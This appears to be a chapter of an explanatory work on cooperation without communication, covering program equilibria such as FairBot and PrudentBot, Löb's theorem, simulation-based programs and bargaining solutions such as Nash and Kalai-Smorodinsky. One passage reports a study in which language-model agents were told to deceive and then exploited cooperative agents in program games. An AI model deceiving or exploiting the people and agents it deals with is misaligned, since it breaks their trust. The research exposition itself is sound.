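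Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. By cooperating she gains 2*K* from his good fortune and can expect 2(*C* + *R*) from his response, so it is worth the cost when

K + C + R > 0.5.

In the dollar game the gift is worth three times its cost, so the sum only has to exceed 1/3. The formula sets this threshold slightly too low, because a player who cares about the other should also count what the other pays to cooperate.

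Reciprocity doesn't require the players to be alike. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can detect lies without thinking like the traveller. Suppose Bob predicts Alice's choice correctly with probability *a*, whichever choice she makes, and cooperates only if he predicts that she will. He then cooperates with probability *a* if she cooperates and 1 − *a* if she defects, so *R* is 2*a* − 1. For the driver, *R* is 0.98. In the dollar game, without kindness or correlation, *a* has to be above 2/3 for Alice to have reason to cooperate. If she thinks it only 50% likely that Bob follows such a policy, *R* is half as large and *a* has to be above 5/6.

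*R* requires Bob to have a good model of Alice and a policy that responds to it, which sets it apart from other forms of correlation, though some people would count it as one. The decision theories also treat it differently. Under EDT, Alice should count *R* however Bob makes his prediction, but under CDT she should count it only if he simulates her in so much detail that she can't rule out being the simulated Alice, whose choice would cause his.

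### The regress

The driver's task is fairly easy because the traveller's decision in the city doesn't depend on a prediction of the driver. If Alice and Bob both reciprocate, Bob has to predict what Alice will predict about him, which depends on what she thinks he will predict about her, and so on. If each tries to predict the other by simulation, the simulated Bob starts simulating Alice, and neither reaches a decision.

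They could instead look for a pair of actions that fits both policies, but there may be several such pairs or none. If each cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If Alice did what she predicted Bob would do, and Bob did the opposite of what he predicted Alice would do, their predictions couldn't both be correct.

Game theorists study this problem with program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz observes that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, which gives "I will cooperate if you will cooperate" an exact meaning.

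The simplest program that sustains cooperation, like Howard's MIRROR, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call such a program CliqueBot. If two people both submit it to the dollar game, they are in equilibrium, because if either switched to another program, the other's CliqueBot would defect.

CliqueBot avoids the regress because it makes no prediction, but it is very brittle. In *49*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI safety, Oesterheld explained that two such programs defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one is written as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of the original wording (Filan, 2026). Looser comparisons of text are easy to exploit. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs checked their opponent's code for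 a particular word, and the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot tests what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe how programs run. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

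Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although the regress seems to return because each needs a proof about the other's search for a proof. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, whose argument relies on a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a formal system can prove the claim "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can also prove. We might expect a system to prove the claim for every *P*, since the claim means only that the system's proofs are reliable.

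Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If *A* is provable, the second FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so *B* is true. In the same way, if *B* is provable, *A* is true. Both facts follow from the programs' code, so the axioms prove them.
2. Therefore, if *A* and *B* are both provable, they are both true.
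3. Anyone who can prove the combined statement "*A* and *B*" can prove each half of it.
4. The axioms therefore prove that if "*A* and *B*" is provable, then "*A* and *B*" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "*A* and *B*". Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The last step is surprising, so here is why Löb's theorem holds. The proof uses a statement *S* that refers to itself and amounts to "if *S* is provable, then *P* is true". Suppose *S* is provable. The system can then also prove that *S* is provable, and combining this with *S* gives a proof of *P*. This argument can be formalized within the system, so the system proves that if *S* is provable, *P* is provable. By assumption, it also proves that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. Together these imply that if *S* is provable, *P* is true, which is *S*. The system has now proved *S*, and *P* follows. The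 self-reference replaces the endless stack of predictions about predictions, and the proof is finite.

The argument doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, we could swap the labels. Two programs that search for a proof of defection, and defect if they find one, will defect against each other by the same five steps. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent for a pair of reciprocators, and which one results depends on what the programs search for.

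FairBot can't be implemented exactly as described, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. A real version has to give up after checking all the proofs up to some length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two of these programs cooperate once the limit is high enough. With a very low limit, neither finds a proof, and both defect.

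Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also describes a program by Critch, Dennis and Russell that is closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's cooperation, whereas Hofstadter's players had to assume that others would choose as they did. Against a copy, the proof is trivial because both sides of the implication are the same statement.

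### Exploiting an unconditional cooperator

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could save a dollar by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. In their example, someone with a cold wonders whether to stay at home. The virus has in a sense "cooperated" with her, because it could have mutated into something that would put her in hospital but hasn't. Nobody would think she should repay it by going out and infecting her friends.

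They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. FairBot passes, but PrudentBot can prove this only with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot can't rule out that FairBot would find a proof of the false statement that the defector cooperates, and would therefore cooperate with it. The axiom has to be added because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents this theorem as the special case of Löb's theorem in which *P* is a contradiction.

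| | Meets a copy of itself | Meets FairBot | Meets an unconditional cooperator | Meets an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot looks like the best of the three, but exploiting a generous program can be risky if a clever opponent wrote it. Oesterheld described to Filan a case in which the opponent picks at random from a list of programs. The first cooperates with everyone, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that exploits the first will then face defection whenever the opponent picks the second. So it matters whether the generous opponent is acting strategically.

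No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

### Simulations that stop

Programs can also avoid the regress without proofs. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

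Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε at 5%. Alice's program will probably run Bob's, which will probably run Alice's again, but each time there is a 5% chance that the program cooperates without simulating the other. This happens after 19 simulations on average. Each program above it then copies that cooperation, up to the original. Both programs therefore cooperate for certain, even though each has only a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

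We can check in the dollar game whether it pays to defect against this program. If someone's program cooperates with probability *p*, Oesterheld's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The person can therefore expect

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p

dollars. This increases with *p* as long as 3(1 − ε) is more than 1, so full cooperation is the best reply whenever ε is below 2/3. Oesterheld gives the same limit. A small ε is better against defectors, because the program loses a dollar to them with probability ε, which is 5 cents on average in this example. But a smaller ε also means a longer chain of simulations, and Filan objected that most of this work is wasted.

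Simulation has a big practical advantage over proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that running a large neural network is easy, whereas proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

Programs that use the two different methods can also cooperate with each other. FairBot can derive that the simulation program will cooperate if FairBot does, which is enough for the Löb argument. Oesterheld shows that FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulation program and the program that checks whether its own cooperation implies the other's all cooperate with one another, though PrudentBot needs a small adjustment because the simulation program occasionally cooperates even with an unconditional defector. None of them cooperates with CliqueBot.

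CliqueBot is thus a mechanical version of cooperation between copies. It cooperates only with programs like itself, so it defects even against different programs that would have cooperated with it. FairBot responds to how a program behaves, and Barasz and colleagues prove that it treats two programs the same if they provably behave the same way towards everyone. A FairBot can cooperate with another written in a different programming language, and even with one that uses axioms incompatible with its own. The two need to share much less than a decision process. Each must cooperate when it predicts that the other will, and each must be predictable by the other's method.

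### Agreeing on a deal

The five steps of the Löb argument don't involve payoffs or require the two programs to have the same options, so FairBot can be adapted for Alice and Bob. In the version of their game where Alice has $6, Bob has $12 and each makes a single product, Alice's program makes staples if it can prove that Bob's makes paperclips, and Bob's makes paperclips if it can prove that Alice's makes staples. If its proof search fails, each program makes what its owner wants. The argument works with *A* as "Alice's program makes staples" and *B* as "Bob's program makes paperclips". They end up with 2 paperclips and 6 staples instead of 1 paperclip and 2 staples, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

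Once Alice and Bob can divide their budgets, their programs can fail to cooperate even if both reciprocate and reason perfectly, because the programs may be written for different deals. Suppose Alice's program will spend her $6 on staples only if it can prove that Bob's will spend all $12 on paperclips. Bob's program will spend $9 on paperclips and $3 on staples if it can prove that Alice's will spend her $6 on staples. Bob's terms would give them 1.5 paperclips and 6.5 staples, which both prefer to making no deal. But Alice's program can't prove that Bob's will spend $12 on paperclips, because Bob's never spends that much on them. Alice's program therefore makes a paperclip, so Bob's can't find its proof either, and they end up with 1 paperclip and 2 staples, the same as with no deal.

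Alice could write a more flexible program that accepts $9. But if Bob expects her program to accept less, he has a reason to offer less, so they have to bargain over which deal is fair. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in games other than the prisoner's dilemma, programs like theirs leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem, which their paper offers no way to solve. They expect coalitions to be harder still, as when three agents who can read each other's code must divide a prize by majority vote.

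Tennenholtz had already shown that there are many deals to choose from. In his general construction, everyone submits the same program, which lists each player's part in a chosen outcome and specifies how the others will punish anyone who submits a different text. Each copy uses its own player's number to look up what to do. Such a program can enforce any outcome in which every player gets at least as much as she could secure if all the others tried to hold her down. In the dollar game, for example, one player could always pay while the other pays 60% of the time, so the first expects 80 cents and the second $2.40. The first player accepts this because her only alternative is mutual refusal.

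So even a copy-only program can handle players with different options, just as the numbered letters in Platonia five let players follow one rule but act differently. But the deal is now part of the text, so the players have to agree on it word for word before they submit anything. FairBot removes the need for a common text, but not for a deal.

With three or more players, simulation has two further problems. A program that simulates two others starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations each run, so the number of simulations grows exponentially when ε is small. It could instead simulate one of the others at random, but if it saw that player defect, it might not know whether the player was cheating or punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. This makes almost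 all of Tennenholtz's outcomes possible. They also prove that simulation can't achieve all of them without shared randomness.

The players may also lack the facts they need to make a deal. Alice might not know how much Bob gives up to make a paperclip. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the simulation approach to games in which cooperating requires knowing the other players' private information. Its programs can make both their actions and what they disclose depend on the other players' programs. This doesn't help agents who can't send each other anything, because they would have to guess this information.

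### Programs written by language models

Until recently, almost all the work on program games was theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could read and write programs for these games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

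This is easier than FairBot's task. An unconditional cooperator doesn't read its opponent's code, so the models never had to predict a program that was predicting them.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other over ten rounds. Between rounds, each agent saw its opponent's last program and could revise its own. In one version, each round was a ten-move prisoner's dilemma. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. In a simulation of evolution based on these results, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximize their payoff displaced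 both.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies like tit for tat, which only need the history of moves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cooperation without contact, because agents in a ten-move game can reward or punish the last move without having to predict anything.

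### Predicting without readable code

Submitting a program is also a kind of contact, so a causal decision theorist could submit FairBot because of its effects, as with MIRROR. Alice and Bob can't read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and don't think their results show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Filan suggests reading the proofs as a model of agents who have good beliefs about each other, but admits that something like Löb's theorem might not hold for mere beliefs.

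In the 1980s the philosopher David Gauthier defended constrained maximization, an earlier account of conditional cooperation that did not rely on code. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest, whereas a straightforward maximizer defects whenever doing so benefits her. Gauthier thought of people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

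His argument depends on how well people can tell the two types apart. Suppose people meet at random to play the dollar game, and a fraction *r* of them are constrained maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate with probability *s*. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for one of her own kind and pays him with probability *m*. A constrained maximizer can then expect 2*rs* − (1 − *r*)*m* dollars from a meeting, and a straightforward maximizer 3*rm*. The constrained maximizers do better when

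s/m > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

Constrained maximizers must be more than twice as likely to recognize each other as to be fooled if they make up half the population, and more than six times as likely if they make up only a tenth. So translucency can be enough, but the disposition is hard to sustain while it is rare. As Binmore's distinction between dispositions and acts implies, this shows only that it pays to be a constrained maximizer whom others can recognize.

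*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies translucency in program games. Each program receives a belief about the opponent's code rather than the code itself. The belief assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. If it is always certain and correct, this is the ordinary program game. If it is the same whatever the opponent submits, the programs can't respond to each other, and the game is equivalent to choosing actions in the original game. Between these extremes, in experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged under simulated evolution.

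In this model, a belief matters only if it changes with the opponent's policy, and an accurate general forecast may not. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured how 25 language models behaved in 38 standard games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The best predictor of a model's rate was the company that made it, but even that was unreliable over time. Across four generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's. Someone who knew these figures could forecast fairly well what a given model would do. But if Bob's forecast of Alice rests only on the record of agents like her, it will be the same whether or not she helps him this time, and *R* is zero unless her choice is evidence about that whole group.

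Institutions may be easier to predict than individuals. Oesterheld told Filan that governments have published laws and constitutions, and that a rule such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists is a bit like a line of source code. Bob can't predict Alice the way a foreign government might use a constitution to predict a state, because he has nothing of hers to read.

A crude prediction may still be enough if Alice's values are not self-centred. Suppose she is one of 1,000 agents who all want paperclips to exist anywhere, and each has a distant partner. The partners can't tell the 1,000 agents apart, so each partner's chance of helping equals the share of the group that he expects to help. Suppose also that Alice's decision to help is evidence that the share who actually help is one percentage point higher. If she cared only about her own gains, she would be giving something up for an extra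 1% chance of being helped, which is worthwhile only if the help is worth more than 100 times what she gives up. But she cares about all the paperclips. Her decision is evidence that ten more agents help, and if the partners' expectations rise by the same percentage point, about ten more partners help in return. Helping is then worthwhile whenever the help each agent receives is worth more than what each gives up.

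The weak point is the assumption that the partners' expectations will rise too. The partners can't observe the group, so their expectations depend on how they reason about agents like Alice. She has to believe they reason well enough that her own decision is as good evidence of what they expect as it is of what the group will do.

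## Who gets what when symmetry no longer settles it?

Even if Alice is sure that Bob will respond to her choice, she still has to decide how much to do for him. Copies avoid this question because they get equal payoffs whenever they act alike. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) points out that agents who differ can disagree about who should get most of the gains, which turns cooperation into "a negotiation rather than a simple decision". He considers his decision theory incomplete without an agreed method for dividing the gains.

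In one version of Alice and Bob's game, she has $6, he has $12, and both can divide their budgets. If each makes only what they want, together they get 1 paperclip and 2 staples. The Pareto-optimal outcomes run from 3 paperclips and no staples, through 2 paperclips and 6 staples, to no paperclips and 8 staples, where fractions of a paperclip are averages. Alice prefers one end of this range and Bob prefers the other.

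### One sum for everyone

Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperating agents adopt the same new goal, a compromise utility function, and that each pursue it with whatever means she has. Oesterheld makes one demand of this function. If every agent likes one prospect at least as much as another, the function must rank it at least as high. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the function must then be equivalent to a weighted sum,

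u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is agent *i*'s utility function and λᵢ is its weight, which need not be negative.

The agents need little coordination to pursue such a goal if their utilities add up across places, so that the value to Alice of what Bob does never depends on what anyone else does. Suppose both value a paperclip as much as three staples. Alice can make either six staples or one paperclip with her $6, so she makes staples. Bob can make two of either with his $12, so he makes paperclips. Neither has to predict what the other will do. This wouldn't work for the two copies who want a theorem proved only once, because the value of one copy's proof depends on whether the other is already writing it.

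The agents need to use the same weights. If Alice counted a paperclip as seven staples and Bob counted a staple as two paperclips, each would make what they themselves want and there would be no deal. Treutlein proves that when utilities add up, agents who all use the same positive weights always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. If each agent's range of efficient options is also smooth, without corners, agents who use different weights never reach one.

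The reason is that the weights set the rate at which an agent gives up one aim for another. Suppose Alice stops helping Bob at a point where she could still give him three units by giving up one of her own, while Bob stops where he could give her one unit by giving up two of his. If both go a little further, Alice loses one unit and gets it back, while Bob gains three and loses two, so he ends up one unit better off and she is no worse off. Where there are corners, as in Alice and Bob's game, the weights can differ somewhat without harm. If one counted a paperclip as two staples and the other as five, they would still reach the same outcome.

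### Setting the weights

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In Alice and Bob's game, any weighting that values a paperclip at between one and six staples leads to 2 paperclips and 6 staples. If a paperclip is worth more than six staples, both make only paperclips and Bob gets nothing. If it is worth less than one, both make only staples and Alice gets nothing. Bad weights can therefore leave someone worse off than no deal would.

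Giving every utility function a weight of 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the scales are arbitrary. We could multiply all of Alice's utilities by 100, and her aim would dominate the sum. A common remedy is to normalize the functions, for instance by setting each agent's worst outcome to 0 and her best to 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who accepted this compromise with a beggar would devote half her resources to his wishes and get little in return. Equal wealth doesn't guarantee a reasonable result either. If one agent cares almost exclusively about a state of the world that can rarely be achieved, while another only divides states into good and bad, the sum will nearly always favour the second.

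Oesterheld is more hopeful about normalizing by variance, which measures how widely an agent's utility varies across the possible outcomes. Under certain assumptions, this normalization gives every agent the same voting power. Treutlein objects with the following game, where player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 does *a* | Player 2 does *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does *a*** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
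| **Player 1 does *b*** | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

Each player does better with *a* whatever the other does, so without a deal they get 0 each. If we count the four outcomes equally, the two players' payoffs have the same variance, so normalizing by variance gives both functions the same weight. The sum is then largest when player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. Player 1 should refuse this compromise, because it leaves her a point worse off than no compromise would. Player 2 has nothing to offer her in return in this game, since *a* is already best for both of them.

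Treutlein concludes that agents should choose the outcome directly and, if they want weights, derive them from it. Oesterheld would instead look for weights that give everyone the same expected gain. This still requires comparing one agent's utility with another's, but a mistake would only change how they divide the gains. But suitable weights may not exist. In the cake game, maximising any weighted sum gives each flavour to whoever has the highest weighted value for it. With two flavours and three players, someone gets no cake, and she has no reason to agree unless she accepted the weights before she knew her position. If two players tie for a flavour, the sum is the same whichever of them gets it, so the weights don't determine who should.

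### Two ways to divide the gains

Bargaining theory chooses an outcome from two pieces of information, the set of payoffs the players can achieve and the disagreement point, which is what they get if they reach no compromise. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. Write x₁ and x₂ for the players' payoffs and d₁ and d₂ for their payoffs at the disagreement point. In the Nash bargaining solution, neither player gets less than at the disagreement point, and the outcome maximizes the product of their gains,

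(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂).

Rescaling one player's utility multiplies every such product by the same number, so it doesn't change which outcome is best.

In the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, each player gets the same fraction of the largest gain she could hope for. If m₁ and m₂ are the best payoffs each could achieve, the solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome where

(x₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂).

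We can apply both to Alice and Bob, with 1 paperclip and 2 staples as the disagreement point. Let *x* be the number of paperclips. Up to x = 2, Bob is the one who switches, so each extra paperclip means one fewer staple. There are then 8 − x staples, and the product of gains is (x − 1)(6 − x), which rises until x = 2. Beyond that, Alice has to switch, and each extra paperclip means six fewer staples. There are then 18 − 6x staples, and the product is (x − 1)(16 − 6x), which falls. The Nash solution is therefore 2 paperclips and 6 staples.

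Alice's best possible outcome is 3 paperclips, a gain of 2, and Bob's is 8 staples, a gain of 6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution keeps their actual gains in the same ratio, so Bob must gain three times as many staples as Alice gains paperclips. This gives 16 − 6*x* = 3(*x* − 1), so *x* is 19/9, or about 2.11.

| | Paperclips | Staples | Alice's share of her largest gain | Bob's share of his largest gain |
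|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No deal** | 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| **Nash** | 2 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 2.11 | 5.33 | 56% | 56% |

Alice does slightly better under Kalai-Smorodinsky, where she keeps 67 cents of her $6 for paperclips. Bob makes only paperclips under both solutions, so if Alice followed one and Bob the other, the outcome would still be Pareto-optimal. In other games, following different solutions may leave agents worse off, and Treutlein leaves open by how much.

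Weights alone also can't single out the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. It maximizes a weighted sum only if a paperclip is worth exactly six staples. With those weights, Alice is indifferent about how to spend her money, so she has to know the intended outcome as well as the weights.

Both solutions are Pareto-optimal, treat the players alike and ignore the scale of their utilities. They differ in how they treat options that nobody ends up using. If every outcome with more than 6 staples were ruled out, the Nash solution would stay the same, because the players weren't going to choose those outcomes. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, Bob would get fewer than 5 staples, because his best possible outcome would be worse. Supporters of Kalai-Smorodinsky consider this fair because they think a player with better prospects should do better.

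Treutlein disagrees and thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also undercounts aims that several players share. Suppose three players divide a surplus of 1, and two of them have the same aim, so both benefit from whatever goes to it. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives half the surplus to each aim. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared aim, as if each player had brought a third.

For agents who can't talk, it matters more which solution the others will think of. Treutlein favours Nash's solution as the likelier Schelling point. Several different sets of plausible axioms lead to it, and so does a model in which players take turns making offers, as the risk of talks breaking down shrinks to zero. His literature searches also returned more than ten times as many papers on it. He admits that this could partly reflect Nash's fame and earlier publication, neither of which helps predict what a distant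 civilization will find natural.

Even among people, the choice of solution depends on circumstances. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which outcomes a society can most easily sustain as a norm when people can break it at a cost. The answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else, depending on what he assumes about these costs. Nalebuff (2019), who negotiated with a partner 2,000 times the size of his own side, observes that when two views of fairness conflict, each side picks the one that favours it. Alice would therefore have a motive to find Kalai-Smorodinsky more natural, and Bob to prefer Nash.

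### What happens without a deal?

Both solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if negotiations fail. Alice and Bob never negotiate, so it is unclear what "no agreement" means for them. The obvious candidate is the Nash equilibrium, in which each pursues only their own aim.

In 1953 Nash proposed a different disagreement point, the threat point. Each player chooses in advance what she will do if there is no agreement, knowing that both will then apply Nash's bargaining solution from that point. She therefore picks the action that gives her the best eventual deal, even if she would hate to carry it out. Treutlein illustrates this with a game in which one player picks a row and the other a column, with the row player's payoff listed first.

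| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the row player plays Bottom, the column player plays Middle, and each gets 3. The column player could threaten to play Right instead, which would lower her own payoff by only 1 and the row player's by 6. The deal they reach depends on whether the disagreement point is the equilibrium or the threatened outcome.

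| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium: 3, 3** | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Threat point: −3, 2** | 2.5, 4.75 | 3.29, 4.36 |

The two solutions agree when bargaining starts from the equilibrium. The threat shifts the gains towards the column player under both solutions, and under Nash's it leaves the row player with less than the 3 she would have had without bargaining.

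Threats only make sense for players who can commit to carrying them out, and Treutlein thinks rational agents shouldn't give in to coercion. Since distant agents can't issue threats, he expects threats to matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining. But he doesn't dismiss them, because agents who work out what to expect of each other by imagining a negotiation may imagine threats as part of it. The outcome based on the threat point is also a dependency equilibrium, so agents could hold beliefs that would make it rational.

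In the game as described, Alice and Bob can't threaten each other, because when each makes their own product, they already do what is best for themselves and worst for the other. Bob could threaten Alice if he could also destroy paperclips.

### Leaving some players out

With three or more players, a compromise that benefits everyone can still fail because some of them would do better on their own. A compromise is coalitionally stable if no subgroup can leave it and get more for all its members. In one of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 each choose whether to pursue their own aim, to help each other or to help all three. Player 3 can only usefully help herself. Their choices can lead to these payoffs:

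| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each pursues her own aim** | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **Players 1 and 2 help all three** | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| **Players 1 and 2 help only each other** | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Everyone prefers the general compromise to no cooperation. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by leaving player 3 out, as in Finnveden's game with three buttons. If player 3 insists on the 15 she would get without cooperation, no stable compromise exists, because no outcome gives her 15 and the others 8 each.

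A player who contributes little can also make a compromise unstable. In another example, two players can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash solution for all three players gives those two only 4.33 each, while the third, who can do little for them, gets 5.67. Treutlein finds that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem, since it also gives the third player the largest gain.

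Treutlein proves that if utilities add up, a stable compromise always exists, provided that those who are left out respond with efficient compromises of their own rather than threats. But this compromise may leave someone worse off than if everyone had pursued their own aims. He considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, and suggests using what each player could get for herself if the others made whichever efficient compromises were worst for her. In the first example, this would lower player 3's fallback from 15 to 5. That would make stability possible, but player 3 may reasonably ask why her starting point should assume that the others have already excluded her.

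### If the players could pay each other

Much of this disagreement disappears when two players can pay each other in money that both value equally. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that the main solutions that allow for threats then give the same answer. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, and calculate it by splitting the game into two parts.

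In their example, two hot dog vendors each choose between a beach with 100 customers and an airport with 40. The first vendor earns $2 per customer and the second earns $1. If both go to the same place, they share its customers equally. The first vendor's profit is listed first.

| | Second vendor at the beach | Second vendor at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| **First vendor at the beach** | $100, $50 | $200, $40 |
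| **First vendor at the airport** | $80, $100 | $40, $20 |

1. In the cooperative part, both vendors receive the average of the two profits in each cell. Their interests are identical, so they choose the cell with the highest average, which is $120. The first vendor goes to the beach and the second to the airport.
2. In the competitive part, each vendor receives half the difference between her profit and the other's. Whatever one gains the other loses. Both do best by going to the beach, where the first vendor is $25 ahead and the second $25 behind.
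3. Adding the two parts gives the first vendor $145 and the second $95.

The vendors carry out only the cooperative part. The first earns $200 at the beach, the second earns $40 at the airport, and the first pays the second $55. She pays because the second vendor could have gone to the beach too, which would have cut the first vendor's profit to $100. We can check the payment against what they would earn if both went to the beach, which is $100 and $50. Cooperation adds $90 to their total, and each gets half.

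Without side payments, the two vendors would toss a coin for the beach under the Nash solution, the first averaging $140 and the second $70. Both do better when they can pay each other, because the more profitable vendor can then always have the beach.

The coco value still has the problem of threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes it as the result of a contest in which each player picks a fallback strategy, and then the players maximize their total and split the surplus equally. The best fallback is the one that puts a player furthest ahead of the other, so a player can benefit from choosing one that would cost her one dollar if it would cost the other player two dollars. The vendors' fallbacks happen to be what they would do anyway.

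Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only value with six properties they consider desirable, including that a player never loses by having more options or more information. Their method covers only two players, because the competitive part has no comparable solution for larger groups. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) builds on Nash's treatment of threats to develop a value for more players, and this value matches the coco value when there are two.

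Alice and Bob can't use the coco value, since they can't send each other money and have no common unit for paperclips and staples. The closest they can come to paying each other is to change what they produce, and the exchange rate between paperclips and staples depends on which of them makes the change.

### Not knowing what the other wants

So far Alice has known what Bob wants. In ECL she would face a vast number of distant agents and could only guess how many hold each set of values. Treutlein sorts the agents into types according to their values and options. He assumes that utilities add up and that all agents of a type act alike. With so many agents, what Alice produces for herself hardly affects how well her aim does overall. That depends on what everyone else produces, including the others of her own type, who will compromise if she does.

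Write p(t′|t) for the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to another agent being of type *t′*. Let G(t′) be how much more each agent of type *t′* contributes to her aim under the compromise, and let *L* be how much less each agent of her own type contributes. The compromise benefits type *t* if

the sum of p(t′|t) × G(t′) over all other types ≥ p(t|t) × L.

Suppose every distant agent is like either Alice or Bob, and the compromise is for each to make what the other type wants. Alice's type then gets two more paperclips from each agent like Bob and one fewer from each agent like Alice, so Alice expects to gain only if she thinks at least a third of the others are like Bob. Bob's type gets six more staples from each agent like Alice and two fewer from each agent like Bob, so Bob needs to think at least a quarter are like Alice. Doubting that the other type reasons in a suitable way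 has the same effect as doubting that it exists.

How fast the gains shrink depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Treutlein considers two types of agents in mirror-image positions. Each agent divides its resources between the two types' aims and assigns probability *q* to another agent being of the other type. The percentages below, calculated from his formulas, show how much each type gains under the Nash solution compared with pursuing only its own aim.

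| Probability *q* of the other type | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic utility, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| **25%** | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
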